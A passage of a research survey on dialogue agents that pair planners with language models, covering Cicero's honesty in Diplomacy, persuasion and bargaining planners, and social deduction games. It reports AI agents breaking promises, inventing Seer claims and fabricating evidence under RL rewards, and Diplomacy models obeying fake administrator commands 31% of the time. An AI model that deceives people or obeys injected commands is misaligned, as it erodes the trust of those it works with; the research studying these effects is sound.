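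The errors may not be spread so evenly. Many of the false alarms come from sentences the program misreads, and it might misread a constant share of all messages. The expert check found one false alarm in about 250 messages that contained no broken commitment. Removing false alarms at that rate and correcting for missed cases gives broken-commitment rates of about 0.5% for Cicero and 1.6% for people, a threefold difference. But if the program misreads people's messages more often than Cicero's imitations of them, the real difference is smaller than the one in the table. The published counts from the check combine all senders, so they cannot be used to check this.

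Counting per message also favours Cicero, because it wrote more to each person. Based on the number of people in the games, a Cicero had a human partner to write to in between 262 and 282 cases, and a person had one in between 132 and 152. The program flagged about one broken commitment for every five cases in which Cicero was the writer, and about one for every four in which a person was. Over a whole game, a person would therefore have met almost as many broken commitments from Cicero as from a human partner.

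A player can break a commitment without lying, for example by sincerely agreeing to a move, then changing their mind and forgetting to mention it. Many lies also involve no specific move. In one of the study's games, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance, and the person playing Italy answered "Of course!" without meaning it. The program could not detect this lie because Italy had not promised any particular order.

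In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted the 842 lies that Peskov and colleagues had collected from human games and found that only 286 were about moves. The others included false excuses and pretended loyalty. A count of lies about moves would also miss Cicero's apologies for messages it had supposedly not seen.

That later paper also presents a better lie detector, which uses Cicero's value function to test whether an offer is too good to be true. For each proposal, it estimates what the recipient would gain if the sender were honest, what the recipient would lose if the sender broke their word, and what the sender would gain from the recipient's cooperation. A classifier combines these values with the text of the message. On 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which were lies, the detector had a precision of 0.95, compared with about 0.15 for a language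 model that classified the messages directly.

### Suspicion

People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. By the program's count, however, Cicero broke its commitments half as often per message as people did.

Players' suspicions were a poor guide to honesty. People told each other 45 deliberate lies and suspected 162 of each other's messages, but only five of the suspected messages were lies. A random selection of 162 messages would have included about three. The 14.4% is better read as a measure of distrust, which is unsurprising because the players had been expecting a program. In the survey, 45% of responses agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players did.

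People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues give these as 3.7% and 0.6%, which are shares of all the messages people sent. Counted separately, about 5.3% of the messages to Cicero and 2.0% of the messages between people were marked as lies. The team attributes the difference to people believing that Cicero did not hold grudges.

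Jonathan May, one of the study's authors, was harsher about Cicero's messages than these figures suggest. Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, quotes him as calling them "garbage" and saying, "What it's saying is things a Diplomacy player has said before." This fairly describes the small talk and explanations, which Cicero's intents do not control, but it fits Cicero's statements about its own moves much less well, since the program found few that contradicted its orders. A low average does not rule out serious individual betrayals, and *AI Deception* (2023) uses transcripts of such cases to dispute Meta's description of Cicero as largely honest.

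### Persuasion

Wongkamjan and colleagues count a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient makes the suggested move and had not planned it before the negotiation. The researchers took people's plans from the moves they had entered, and Cicero's from its intents. The program was more reliable here, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
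|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. Cicero succeeded with people less often than people did, in roughly 60 of 560 attempts compared with 38 of 180. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

It could have several causes, however. Cicero's messages may have been less convincing, or the players, who knew some of their opponents were programs, may have preferred to work with anyone who seemed human. In the survey, 52% of responses disagreed with the statement "I was able to make plans with the AIs", compared with 31% for plans with other players.

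Cicero's planner is a third possible cause. It limits Cicero to requesting moves that the other player is already fairly likely to make, and under this definition, requesting a move the player had already planned does not count as persuasion. A human negotiator may attempt more, such as talking a neighbour out of an attack. This limit keeps Cicero's requests realistic but probably makes it look less persuasive.

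### Cicero with its messages scrambled

Is Cicero's success due to its messages or to its moves? To find out, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven countries. In every game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four were silent. The three communicated in one of the following ways, each for 60 games:

- They sent ordinary Cicero messages.
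- They sent only the messages that the AMR program recognised as being about game actions.
- They sent random messages from old human games, matched only by sender, recipient and year.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then used a regression to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the country. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The most successful kind of communication, which let through only messages about game actions, added just 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9).

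Random messages have no connection to the sender's intent. If the intents had been a major source of Cicero's strength in these games, breaking that connection should have left it with fewer centres, but the team could not detect a loss. This agrees with the Meta team's own simulations, in which Cicero did no worse without intents.

The experiment has limits even as a test of Cicero against itself. An average player ends with 4.9 centres, so the interval includes a benefit of nearly a fifth of that score. Each copy that could write also had only two partners who could write back. In a different test by Bakhtin and colleagues, a single Cicero that sent no messages and ignored the ones it received played against six ordinary copies. It scored 10.5%, clearly below an equal share. Being the only player left out of the conversation seems to lower a player's score more than having poor conversations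 does.

The larger problem is that Cicero's planner assigns no value to having been treated well. Suggestions from one copy changed another copy's plans only 7.0% of the time, so even an excellent message was unlikely to have much effect. People, by contrast, can be charmed or offended, and they may remember a kindness for several in-game years.

Human games do suggest that conversation matters. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* used a language model to label the tactics in messages from webDiplomacy games and compared them with each player's yearly gain in supply centres. All eight tactics studied correlated with larger gains, most strongly discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers with the same number of centres. These are only correlations, and a player whose alliance is going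 well has more to talk about. But if rapport does help to win games against people, self-play between copies of Cicero would miss most of that benefit.

Bakhtin and colleagues calculated that their no-press agent Diplodocus would have coordinated 1.6 supported moves per game in Cicero's positions from the league, compared with Cicero's 2.6. Some of that difference comes from what Cicero learned and arranged by talking, but the comparison does not measure how much of the 25.8% score depended on coordinated moves.

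To separate the effect of the intents from that of the planner, researchers would need to run games against people in which Cicero kept the same planner but its language model wrote without intents. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a similar test of five to ten more games, in which people would receive only Cicero's messages about moves. Those games would test how much Cicero's other messages matter to people, but the planner would still choose the intents behind every message they received.

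## Separate planners for large language models

General-purpose language models follow instructions in ordinary language, so a planner can direct them without the labelled intents that Cicero needed. Since 2023, researchers have paired such models with separate planners and tried them on bargaining, emotional support, persuasion and a social deduction game.

The systems differ mainly in what the planner passes to the model that writes the message. Some planners pick a strategy from a fixed list and send it as a written instruction, while others pick a whole persona with its own examples. A planner can also work with types of statement that the system found in the model's own dialogue, or send vectors of numbers instead of words.

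### A strategy written out as an instruction

*Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPDPP, which many later systems use as a baseline. Its planner is RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model. Before each of the agent's turns, RoBERTa reads the conversation and picks a strategy from a list written by experts. There are 11 strategies for haggling over Craigslist items, eight for emotional support, and five for teaching a student to translate a sentence into Italian.

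A lookup table then turns the strategy into an instruction. "Propose a counter price", for example, becomes "Please propose a new price or a new price range." ChatGPT receives this instruction along with the conversation and writes the message. Its parameters stay frozen.

The planner first learned to imitate the strategies people used in labelled conversations. It then practised in 1,000 simulated conversations, in which one copy of ChatGPT played the agent and another played the seller, patient or student. After each exchange, a third copy judged progress by answering a multiple-choice question ten times, and the program averaged the answers into a score. The conversation ended when the score passed a threshold or after eight turns. The planner received the final score as its reward and lost 0.1 points for each earlier turn, to discourage long conversations.

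The table compares ChatGPT without a planner to three versions of PPDPP. A price score of 0 means the buyer (the agent) paid the seller's listed price, and 1 means it paid its own target price. Deng and colleagues scored failed negotiations as 0. Dividing the average score by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal gives the average for successful negotiations.

| Planner | Deals reached | Price score | Price score per deal | Emotional support successes | Tutoring successes |
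|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.16 | 0.41 | 77% | 69% |
| Imitation only | 66% | 0.23 | 0.34 | 73% | 80% |
| RL only | 62% | 0.34 | 0.54 | 84% | 82% |
| Imitation, then RL | 61% | 0.34 | 0.55 | 85% | 84% |

The planner trained only to imitate people reached the most deals, but at worse prices than ChatGPT got without a planner. Adding reinforcement learning led to slightly fewer deals but much better prices. The full planner's lead over plain ChatGPT is large in bargaining (115 deals against 72 in 188 negotiations), but in emotional support it is only ten conversations out of 130, which could be due to chance.

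PPDPP's planner can tell the buyer to make a counter-offer, but unlike the manager in the Craigslist system of 2018, it leaves the price to the language model. This mattered when Deng and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Both got better prices but fewer deals, apparently because ChatGPT compromised more readily.

*RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to simulated legal consultations, where the agent has to draw out facts that its client would rather withhold. The planner picks from a pool of prompts, some direct and some adversarial. After each answer, it receives a reward equal to the share of the still-missing information that the answer supplied. The trained planner uncovered more than any fixed prompt did, but calculating the reward requires knowing all the hidden facts in advance, which is possible only with simulated clients.

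### Searching the list during the conversation

A planner can also look ahead instead of learning a policy beforehand. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) does this without any training. It prompts a language model to suggest strategies, write the agent's messages, play the user and estimate how well the conversation is going, while a search program compares where each strategy leads. *Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches, using a fast learned policy for familiar situations and a slower search for difficult ones.

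Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UP-NRPA*, returned to search without training and added a portrait of the user, which describes the person's personality and style of making decisions. The planner keeps a weight for each strategy on the list. It plays out a whole simulated conversation, picking strategies with probabilities that depend on their weights, and scores the result. After each simulation, it shifts the weights towards the strategies in the best conversation found so far. For every turn of that conversation, the strategy *a* that the agent used gains weight and every other strategy *a*′ loses some:

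w(*a*) ← w(*a*) + α(1 − P(*a*))

w(*a*′) ← w(*a*′) − αP(*a*′)

Here P is the current probability of a strategy and α is the learning rate. Suppose four strategies have equal weights and α is 1. One update adds 0.75 to the successful strategy's weight and subtracts 0.25 from each of the others, which raises the successful strategy's probability from 25% to 48%. Later simulations therefore concentrate on variations of what has worked. A second level of search can repeat this procedure and keep the best result.

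With two levels of search and Qwen2.5-14B as the language model, UP-NRPA reached a deal in every Craigslist negotiation, with a price score of 0.69, and succeeded in every emotional support conversation. It also persuaded 98% of simulated users to donate to a charity. With GPT-4o mini, the price score was 0.91, which means the simulated sellers agreed to prices close to the buyer's target.

These numbers are hard to compare with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues list success rates without a planner of 38% for deals and 77% for emotional support conversations. These match the 2023 PPDPP results, which came from an older model and different simulated users. Comparisons within the same set-up give clearer evidence that search helps. With one level of search, raising the number of iterations from five to 20 increased the success rate from 72% to 91% for deals and from 75% to 97% for donations.

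The test also gives the planner an unusual advantage. The search takes the user's portrait as an input, so the planner can simulate each conversation in advance with the same invented person used in the test. A system talking to a real stranger would have to infer the portrait, and the stranger might not behave like a language model simulating them.

### Separating credit for the strategy and the wording

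PPDPP and UP-NRPA treat every message written from the same strategy as the same action. But two counter-offers can have very different effects depending on the price and tone. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained both the choice of strategy and the writing of the message, using a method called CSTPO. A single model, Qwen3-14B, first writes a strategy label and then a message that follows it. RL changes how the model does both, so the method loses the protection of a frozen speaker.

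The difficulty is in deciding whether a good result came from the strategy or from the words. Let V be the expected result before the agent chooses anything, U the expected result once it has chosen a strategy, and Q the expected result once it has also chosen its exact words. Then

Q − V = (U − V) + (Q − U)

The first bracket is the credit for the strategy and the second is for the wording. To estimate them, the program returns to a saved point in a simulated conversation, tries two strategies with two wordings each, and continues all four versions to the end.

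Suppose V is 0.40 and U is 0.55 for the strategy "ask a question" (these numbers are invented). The message the agent sent leads to a result of 0.50, and another wording of the same question leads to 0.70. The two results average 0.60, so the strategy gets a credit of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. The wording the agent sent gets a credit of 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.05. Training makes the agent more likely to ask a question in this situation but slightly less likely to phrase it that way.

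Ma and colleagues tested each system in 100 simulated conversations per task. The emotional support score combines the user's improvement with the quality of the resulting plan of action. The persuasion score is the share of users who had agreed to donate by the end, and the bargaining score is again the buyer's price score, with failures counted as 0.

| Speaker and planner | Emotional support | Donation persuasion | Bargaining |
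|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no planner | 0.601 | 0.450 | 0.484 |
| GPT-5.5 with PPDPP | 0.585 | 0.430 | 0.489 |
| Qwen3-14B, no planner | 0.539 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3-14B, imitation only | 0.582 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| Qwen3-14B with CSTPO | 0.624 | 0.460 | 0.491 |

PPDPP made essentially no difference to GPT-5.5, although it had greatly improved ChatGPT's bargaining in 2023. Ma and colleagues also tried five other planning methods with GPT-5.5. None beat the model without a planner on persuasion or bargaining, though three did on emotional support. The likeliest explanation is that a strong model already chooses between ordinary tactics at least as well as a small planner choosing from a short list. These simulated users may also respond less to strategy than the earlier ones did.

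CSTPO helped the smaller model, but much of the improvement came before RL, when the model imitated conversations, half of them written by GPT-5.5. RL then added about 0.04 to 0.05 on each task, or four more donors per 100 people on the donation task. When strategy and wording shared one value function instead of having separate estimates, RL left the model worse on all three tasks than it had been after imitation.

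Five annotators also read pairs of conversations without knowing which system had produced them. They compared CSTPO with GPT-5.5 without a planner, GPT-5.5 with PPDPP, and GPT-5.5 with a prompt that asks it to reason about its strategy. The annotators clearly favoured CSTPO in 13 of 27 comparisons and GPT-5.5 in three. In bargaining, they found CSTPO more persuasive than GPT-5.5 without a planner, but less natural. This could be mild language drift, or just the difference between a model with 14 billion parameters and a much stronger one.

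### Choosing a persona for each reply

An instruction such as "ask a question" gives the speaker little guidance on how to talk to a frightened or stubborn person. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) provides much more. Its agent plays a fire-service operator who must persuade a resident to evacuate as a wildfire approaches. One resident, Bob, doesn't want to stop working, and another, Ross, is stranded in a van with elderly passengers who can't walk far.

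The planner chooses among personas built from recorded conversations between human operators and particular residents. Each persona has a description of a persuasion style and a set of example exchanges. Before each reply, the planner converts the resident's recent messages into a vector, estimates each persona's chance of eventually succeeding, and picks the one with the highest chance. GPT-4o mini then writes the message from that persona's description and the most relevant examples.

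The planner learned these estimates from existing dialogues, without practising on simulated residents. A dialogue received a reward of 1 if the resident agreed to evacuate and 0 otherwise. The team used implicit Q-learning, a form of RL that avoids estimating the value of choices absent from the data. Each training dialogue had a single persona throughout, so the data contained no examples of an operator changing style halfway. The planner may have mainly learned to recognise which of the original residents a new person resembles.

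In the first experiment, language models played the residents and human annotators judged the outcomes. DiPS came last, succeeding in 17 of 27 conversations, compared with 22 for GPT-4o mini without a planner and 21 for a version that retrieved examples from all the recorded dialogues. When the team then recruited people to play the residents, DiPS convinced them in 44 of 54 conversations, the model without a planner in 42, and the retrieval version in 35.

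The result with people is encouraging for DiPS, but it succeeded in only two more conversations than the system without a planner. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the design of their simulated residents had obscured the benefits of adapting to each person, so they rewrote the residents. Ross, for instance, would now agree only after hearing a concrete transport plan. They also added residents' concerns to the persona descriptions. In the new simulation, DiPS succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 88% without a planner and 78% with general retrieval.

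This agrees with the human results, but the team had changed both the test and the agent after seeing those results. Comparing different ways of choosing a persona is more informative. Picking one at random each turn succeeded 78% of the time, while keeping one that didn't suit the resident succeeded only 51%. A planner that chooses badly can therefore do far worse than no planner.

Even with a suitable persona, an AI operator may lack a plan for the rescue. Human operators in the earlier recordings convinced Ross in 27 of 29 conversations, while the three AI operators together convinced him in 9 of 18. The AI operators often sounded sensible but didn't commit to a concrete action, such as sending a vehicle. The comparison isn't exact, because in the human conversations, experimenters played Ross using pre-recorded lines.

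### Strategies found in the model's own talk

Cicero's planner could list possible intents because Diplomacy has a finite set of moves. The party game Werewolf, by contrast, consists mostly of talking. Two of seven players are secretly Werewolves, who eliminate another player each night. By day, everyone discusses who the Werewolves might be and votes somebody out. The Seer can check one player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect one player. A player's most important action may be a false claim to be the Seer, and the rules don't define a fixed set of ways to make that claim.

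Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, built the list of strategies from the language model's own statements. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 played against itself and wrote several strategically different statements each time it could speak. The program turned every statement into a vector that represents its meaning and grouped nearby vectors into clusters, each of which became one strategy. These strategies resemble the bargaining agents' learned codes, but they depend on what a message says rather than on its effect.

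With speech reduced to a short list, the program could solve a simplified version of the game by counterfactual regret minimisation, a method best known from poker. The regret for an action is how much better the player would have done by taking it than by following the current policy. For each round *t* of practice, the program adds the new regret to a running total:

R_t(*a*) = R_{t−1}(*a*) + u(*a*, σ_t) − u(σ_t)

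Here σ_t is the current set of policies for all players, u(σ_t) is the player's expected result, and u(*a*, σ_t) is the result if the player takes action *a* instead. Over many rounds, the policy moves towards actions that would have given the player better results. This corrects habits from the language model's training data that opponents could exploit.

The program then uses the planner's regrets to rank the statements that Llama, the speaker, wrote in the same situation, and fine-tunes Llama to prefer the better ones. The fine-tuned model produces new statements, which form new clusters, and the cycle repeats. In the first round, one cluster contained statements in which Werewolves accidentally revealed their role. By the third round, this cluster had disappeared, and others contained invented Seer results and attempts to shift suspicion from a fellow Werewolf.

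Each agent played 100 games as each side against the finished agent.

| Agent | Wins as Werewolves | Wins as villagers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to reason before acting | 58% | 16% |
| Cicero-like, 13 fixed strategies | 66% | 21% |
| Clustered strategies, after three rounds | 73% | 27% |

The full method probably improves on prompting alone, but its lead over the Cicero-like agent is small enough to be due to chance. That agent shares only Cicero's general design. An RL policy chose from 13 acts, such as claiming to be the Seer, and a language model put the choice into words. Xu and colleagues attribute the agent's lower score to its fixed list of acts, which can't expand to include subtler tactics.

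They also tested a version without fine-tuning that passes the chosen strategy directly to Llama. It picks a cluster, shows Llama earlier statements from that cluster as examples, and asks for a new statement. This version won 63% of games as Werewolves and 25% as villagers. After one round of fine-tuning, the figures were 70% and 30%.

### Vectors in place of words

A planner can guide a language model without producing readable text. In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 with two vectors placed before the conversation. A language model converts every word into a vector before processing it, so it can process these two vectors like words even though they match nothing in its vocabulary.

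The planner is a small neural network. It reads Llama's internal summary of the conversation and outputs an action of 64 numbers, which a fixed matrix expands into the two vectors. If *e* is the conversation in vector form, *g* extracts the summary, π is the planner and *W* is the matrix, Llama writes its next message from

π(*g*(*e*))*W* ‖ *e*

where ‖ means that the first part goes in front of the second. Llama's own parameters remain frozen.

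Random vectors would disrupt the model's output, so before RL the team trained π and *W* to reproduce the text Llama would have generated without added vectors. They then added random noise to the planner's actions in 10,000 short conversations, had GPT-3.5 score the results, and trained the planner to choose higher-scoring actions. They kept *W* fixed, so RL had to control only 64 numbers instead of thousands.

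The test used Sotopia, a set of 450 social situations such as negotiating, persuading and working together. GPT-4 judged each conversation on several qualities, including whether the agent achieved its goal and maintained the relationship. With an ordinary Llama 2 as the partner, the unsteered model scored 3.24, the steered model 3.59 and GPT-4 3.53. With Llama 3 as the partner, the scores were 3.25, 3.73 and 3.65. Each score has a margin of about 0.14 (a 68% interval), so steering probably did improve the scores, but the steered model's lead over GPT-4 is within that margin.

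After the first stage of training, the model's score depended heavily on where the vectors were placed. It matched ordinary Llama's 3.24 with vectors at the front, but scored 2.72 with them at the end and 1.67 with them in the middle. Unfamiliar inputs can therefore disrupt normal conversation even when a model's parameters are frozen.

### Simulated partners and model judges

Apart from the conversations with people in the evacuation experiment, all the success rates, scores and wins above come from simulated partners or opponents. In most of the tasks, a language model also decided whether the agent had succeeded.

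The judge's reliability depends on the task. Deng and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 50 conversations per task. It scored between 93 and 95 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. In the first evacuation simulation, the judge's verdicts on success matched people's in only 72% of conversations. It tended to reject agreements that people accepted, such as a conditional promise to leave. A simpler prompt later raised agreement to about 90%.

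A bigger problem is that the simulated partner may not change its position for the same reasons a person would. Deng and colleagues asked annotators to compare ChatGPT's simulated users with human-written conversations, and they found the simulated ones at least as natural. But a simulated seller that sounds natural can still give in far too early or never give in at all.

Ma and colleagues tested this more directly by making better and better offers to simulated sellers from the same point in a conversation. Sellers based on an ordinary prompt changed most sharply when the buyer offered the full asking price with immediate payment, and much less at 98 or 99% of that price. The team's own simulator, which keeps an explicit record of the user's beliefs, intentions and emotions, responded more gradually. The gradual response seems more realistic, but a language model scored the responses, and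 the team has not yet calibrated the simulator against real people.

Changing the simulated user can erase a planner's advantage. In the results Wang and colleagues collected for donation persuasion, PPDPP succeeded 46.3% of the time and plain prompting 46.8%. Like a single model trained by RL, a planner can also overfit to the partner it trained with. CSTPO trained and tested its agent on the same simulator, which GPT-5.5 without a planner had not encountered before the test.

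*Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2025) criticises simulated users and short lists of hand-written strategies, which may be too coarse and leave out important options. It instead discovers strategies in records of real conversations and trains the planner on the same records. Training therefore needs no simulated partner, but new conversations are still needed to test whether the planner's choices work.

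Most of the human evaluations don't fill this gap, because the annotators read finished conversations instead of taking part in them. A reader can judge whether a message is clear or sympathetic, but not whether it would have persuaded them to accept a lower price. People did take part in the conversations in the evacuation experiment, but they played assigned characters and their own homes were not at risk.

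### Readability, range and obedience

| What the planner provides | Can a person read it? | What it can express | How the speaker learns to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction from a list | Yes | A few general tactics | It already follows instructions |
| Persona with examples | Yes, but it is long | A style and typical arguments | It imitates the examples |
| Cluster of statements | Only by reading samples | Tactics the model has already produced | Examples or fine-tuning |
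| Vectors | No | Gradual changes of many kinds | The planner learns which vectors work |

Instructions are the easiest to inspect and change. If an agent asks too many questions, a developer can look at the planner's choices or remove that strategy from the list. The planner can also work with a commercial model whose inner workings are secret. Steering by vectors requires access to them, and the planner has to learn how its vectors affect one particular model.

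A readable instruction reveals only part of what the agent is trying to do. "Propose a new price" leaves out the price, and "ask a question" leaves out what the question is meant to find out. Cicero's intents covered a narrower subject but were much more exact, so a developer could compare them with the message and later with the move. There is no comparable way to check whether an agent that chose a sympathetic persona did what it had planned.

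The speaker also doesn't always follow a clear instruction. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, Bo, Hu and Liu (2026) ran debates between agents based on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Under one set of instructions, the agents had to answer the question and then give one or two pieces of evidence from material they had received. These instructions raised the share of messages containing the material's key phrases from 10% to 32% in the first debate about land use, and from 13% to 25% in the first debate about education. A planner's log of instructions is therefore not a record of what the agent said, although the measure misses paraphrased evidence and larger models probably follow instructions more reliably.

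Examples can make a choice more specific. When Zhang and colleagues removed either the retrieved conversations or the persona descriptions from DiPS and kept the other, success in the final simulation fell from 92% to 80%. The Werewolf agent's improvement after fine-tuning suggests that training the speaker can help further. But this puts part of the strategy in the language model's parameters, where a developer can no longer read it or switch it off.

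A vector has no meaning apart from its effect on the model, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model followed it. The planner learns from the messages that each vector produces, so the model can't misinterpret its instructions. However, nobody can tell from the 64 numbers whether the agent is about to offer a compromise or make a threat.

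## Single models that plan and speak

A capable language model can choose a goal for a conversation and write the message itself, without a separate planner. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model to write out its plans before its message. Others train the model by reinforcement learning on the results of its whole messages, as Facebook's researchers did with far smaller networks in 2017. If such agents negotiate as well as agents with separate planners, developers would need a reason other than performance to use a separate planner.

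### A player with a private diary

*Democratizing Diplomacy* shows what a language model can do with prompting alone. Its test system describes the board to the model in text, listing the neighbouring regions, nearest enemy units and possible orders for each of the player's units. After the players exchange messages, the model writes its intents in a private diary, including whether it will keep its agreements. The prompt includes a warning that the model won't see the full negotiation when it chooses its orders, so the diary entry must record whatever matters. The same model later reads the diary and writes the orders.

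This agent evaluates moves itself, without search or a value function, and can easily write an illegal order. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of its orders, whereas Cicero's planner supplied only legal ones.

To compare models, the team had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. A model that survived until the last year, 1925, scored 25 points plus one for each supply centre, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 and Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6. Mistral-Small averaged 31.1, about the score for surviving with six centres.

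The benchmark used plain prompts. Models often ordered their units to hold, so the team wrote new prompts that demanded attacks and described holding as a sure way to lose. With these prompts, Devstral-Small won nine in ten games as France, up from three in ten. Neither people nor Cicero played in these games, so the results can't show whether a prompted model plays at Cicero's level.

Conversation does not always help such players. In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models play Diplomacy with and without negotiation. With four agents, o1 finished with 17 supply centres without negotiation and 10 with it. GPT-4o went from 15 to 17, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 16. The team suggests that negotiating disrupted o1's planning. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without conversation but by only 0.65 with it, perhaps because o3 was reluctant to attack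 players it had befriended. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A model that reads messages and sets its own plans can also be manipulated through those messages. In another experiment in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, six copies of Mistral-Small treated Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had to win them over. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and fake administrator commands to obey succeeded 31% of the time. A message could also fool Cicero's imitation model, as Russia's false thank-you showed, but Cicero's planner then compared the suggested move with the alternatives.

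### Promises and tactics

*Democratizing Diplomacy* also checked whether four models kept their promises, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises France made, and another compared them with France's next orders. The table shows the share of promises broken.

| Promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stay out of a conflict | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% | 25.3% |
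| Not to attack, or to protect | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% | 34.1% |
| To attack together | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 62.3% |
| To support | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% |

On average, Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises per game and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. These rates can't be compared with the 0.76% for Cicero because that figure was a share of all messages, most of which contained no promise.

The team calls the broken promises betrayals and suggests that the models avoid commitments that limit their freedom. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that a player can keep out of a conflict by doing nothing, but supporting an ally takes a correctly written order for exactly the right move. The second copy of GPT-4o counted failures to act as broken promises, so a model that meant to help but wrote the wrong order would appear to have betrayed its ally. The diary records whether the model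 meant to keep its word, so it could separate betrayals from mistakes, but the published analysis compares only the public promises with the orders.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* looked at style instead of promises. The study had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, reply to the last message in each of 1,000 negotiations from human games. A language model then labelled the tactics in the replies. All three models used personal thoughts and reassurance differently from people. A version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was furthest from human style, with the largest differences in discussing moves and sharing information.

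The models were then fine-tuned on 18,420 human messages from turns after which the sender gained supply centres. This brought their tactics closer to people's, although the gap in personal thoughts and reassurance remained. Like Cicero's rating label, this method has the models imitate better players. The study did not test whether the fine-tuned models win more games.

### Rewarding a message for changing minds

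RL on whole messages has the old problem that it is hard to judge any single sentence from one final score. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem in a version of the game Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks in a small grid of rooms while one secret imposter tries to kill them. When somebody finds a body, the players talk and then vote to eject a suspect.

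Between messages, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for. Let B_t be the sum of the probabilities that the crewmates give to the true imposter at that moment, and let t′ be the previous time the program asked. The crewmate who has just spoken receives

r_t = B_t − B_t′

Suppose three crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and a message raises these to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 (invented numbers). The sum rises from 0.9 to 1.6, so the speaker's reward is 0.7. A second part of the training teaches crewmates to listen by raising the probability they give the true imposter after reading the discussion.

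The model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned without human games. Before this training, it won less than 20% of games as the crewmates. With the full method, it won about twice as often as with RL on game results alone. Most of that gain came from learning to listen, and only a little came from the reward for speaking. When the researchers also trained imposters specifically to beat the crewmates, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

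Sarkar and colleagues criticise Cicero's use of intents because it prevents the part trained by RL from controlling the messages directly, which may limit how good the messages can become. The objection is fair, since Cicero's planner could never learn a better way to phrase a request. But direct control led the crewmates in their own system to sometimes invent evidence, because a false report that convinces the others to suspect the right player receives the same reward as a true one. Adding a penalty for deception to the reward is one possible remedy.

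### Reading the table and moving the vote

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested similar ideas on larger models in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They first rewarded agents only for winning, with erratic results. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 during training and then fell to 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden team tries to sabotage missions, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39.

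The researchers then rewarded two skills separately. For social reading, the agent stated which role it thought each player had, and the program compared this with the actual roles. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in identifying teams in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. For social influence, the reward depended on how other players voted. In one version, the other agents voted on a proposed team before and after reading the trained agent's message, so the program could measure how the message changed their votes. With training, the share of votes that came out as intended rose by 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

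A test that involved no training suggests why an agent needs both skills. The team prompted models playing the villagers in Werewolf to write down their beliefs about the other players, their plan for influencing those players, or both.

| Model | Neither | Beliefs only | Influence plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
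| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |

Qwen3-4B won less often when it planned how to influence other players without first working out whom to suspect. A villager who persuades others to suspect the wrong player helps the Werewolves.

In the last stage, one model played every villager and learned from a weighted sum of the two rewards and smaller rewards for events such as voting out a Werewolf. Its win rate in nine-player games rose from about 10% to at least 95%. It then played 100 games against each of nine other models as the Werewolves, winning between 72% (against Kimi-K2.5) and 96% (against Qwen3-4B). The villagers were all copies of the same trained model, so they may have learned to recognise or follow one another in ways that would fail in a mixed team. The tests didn't check for this because they replaced only the Werewolves.

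### Training both sides

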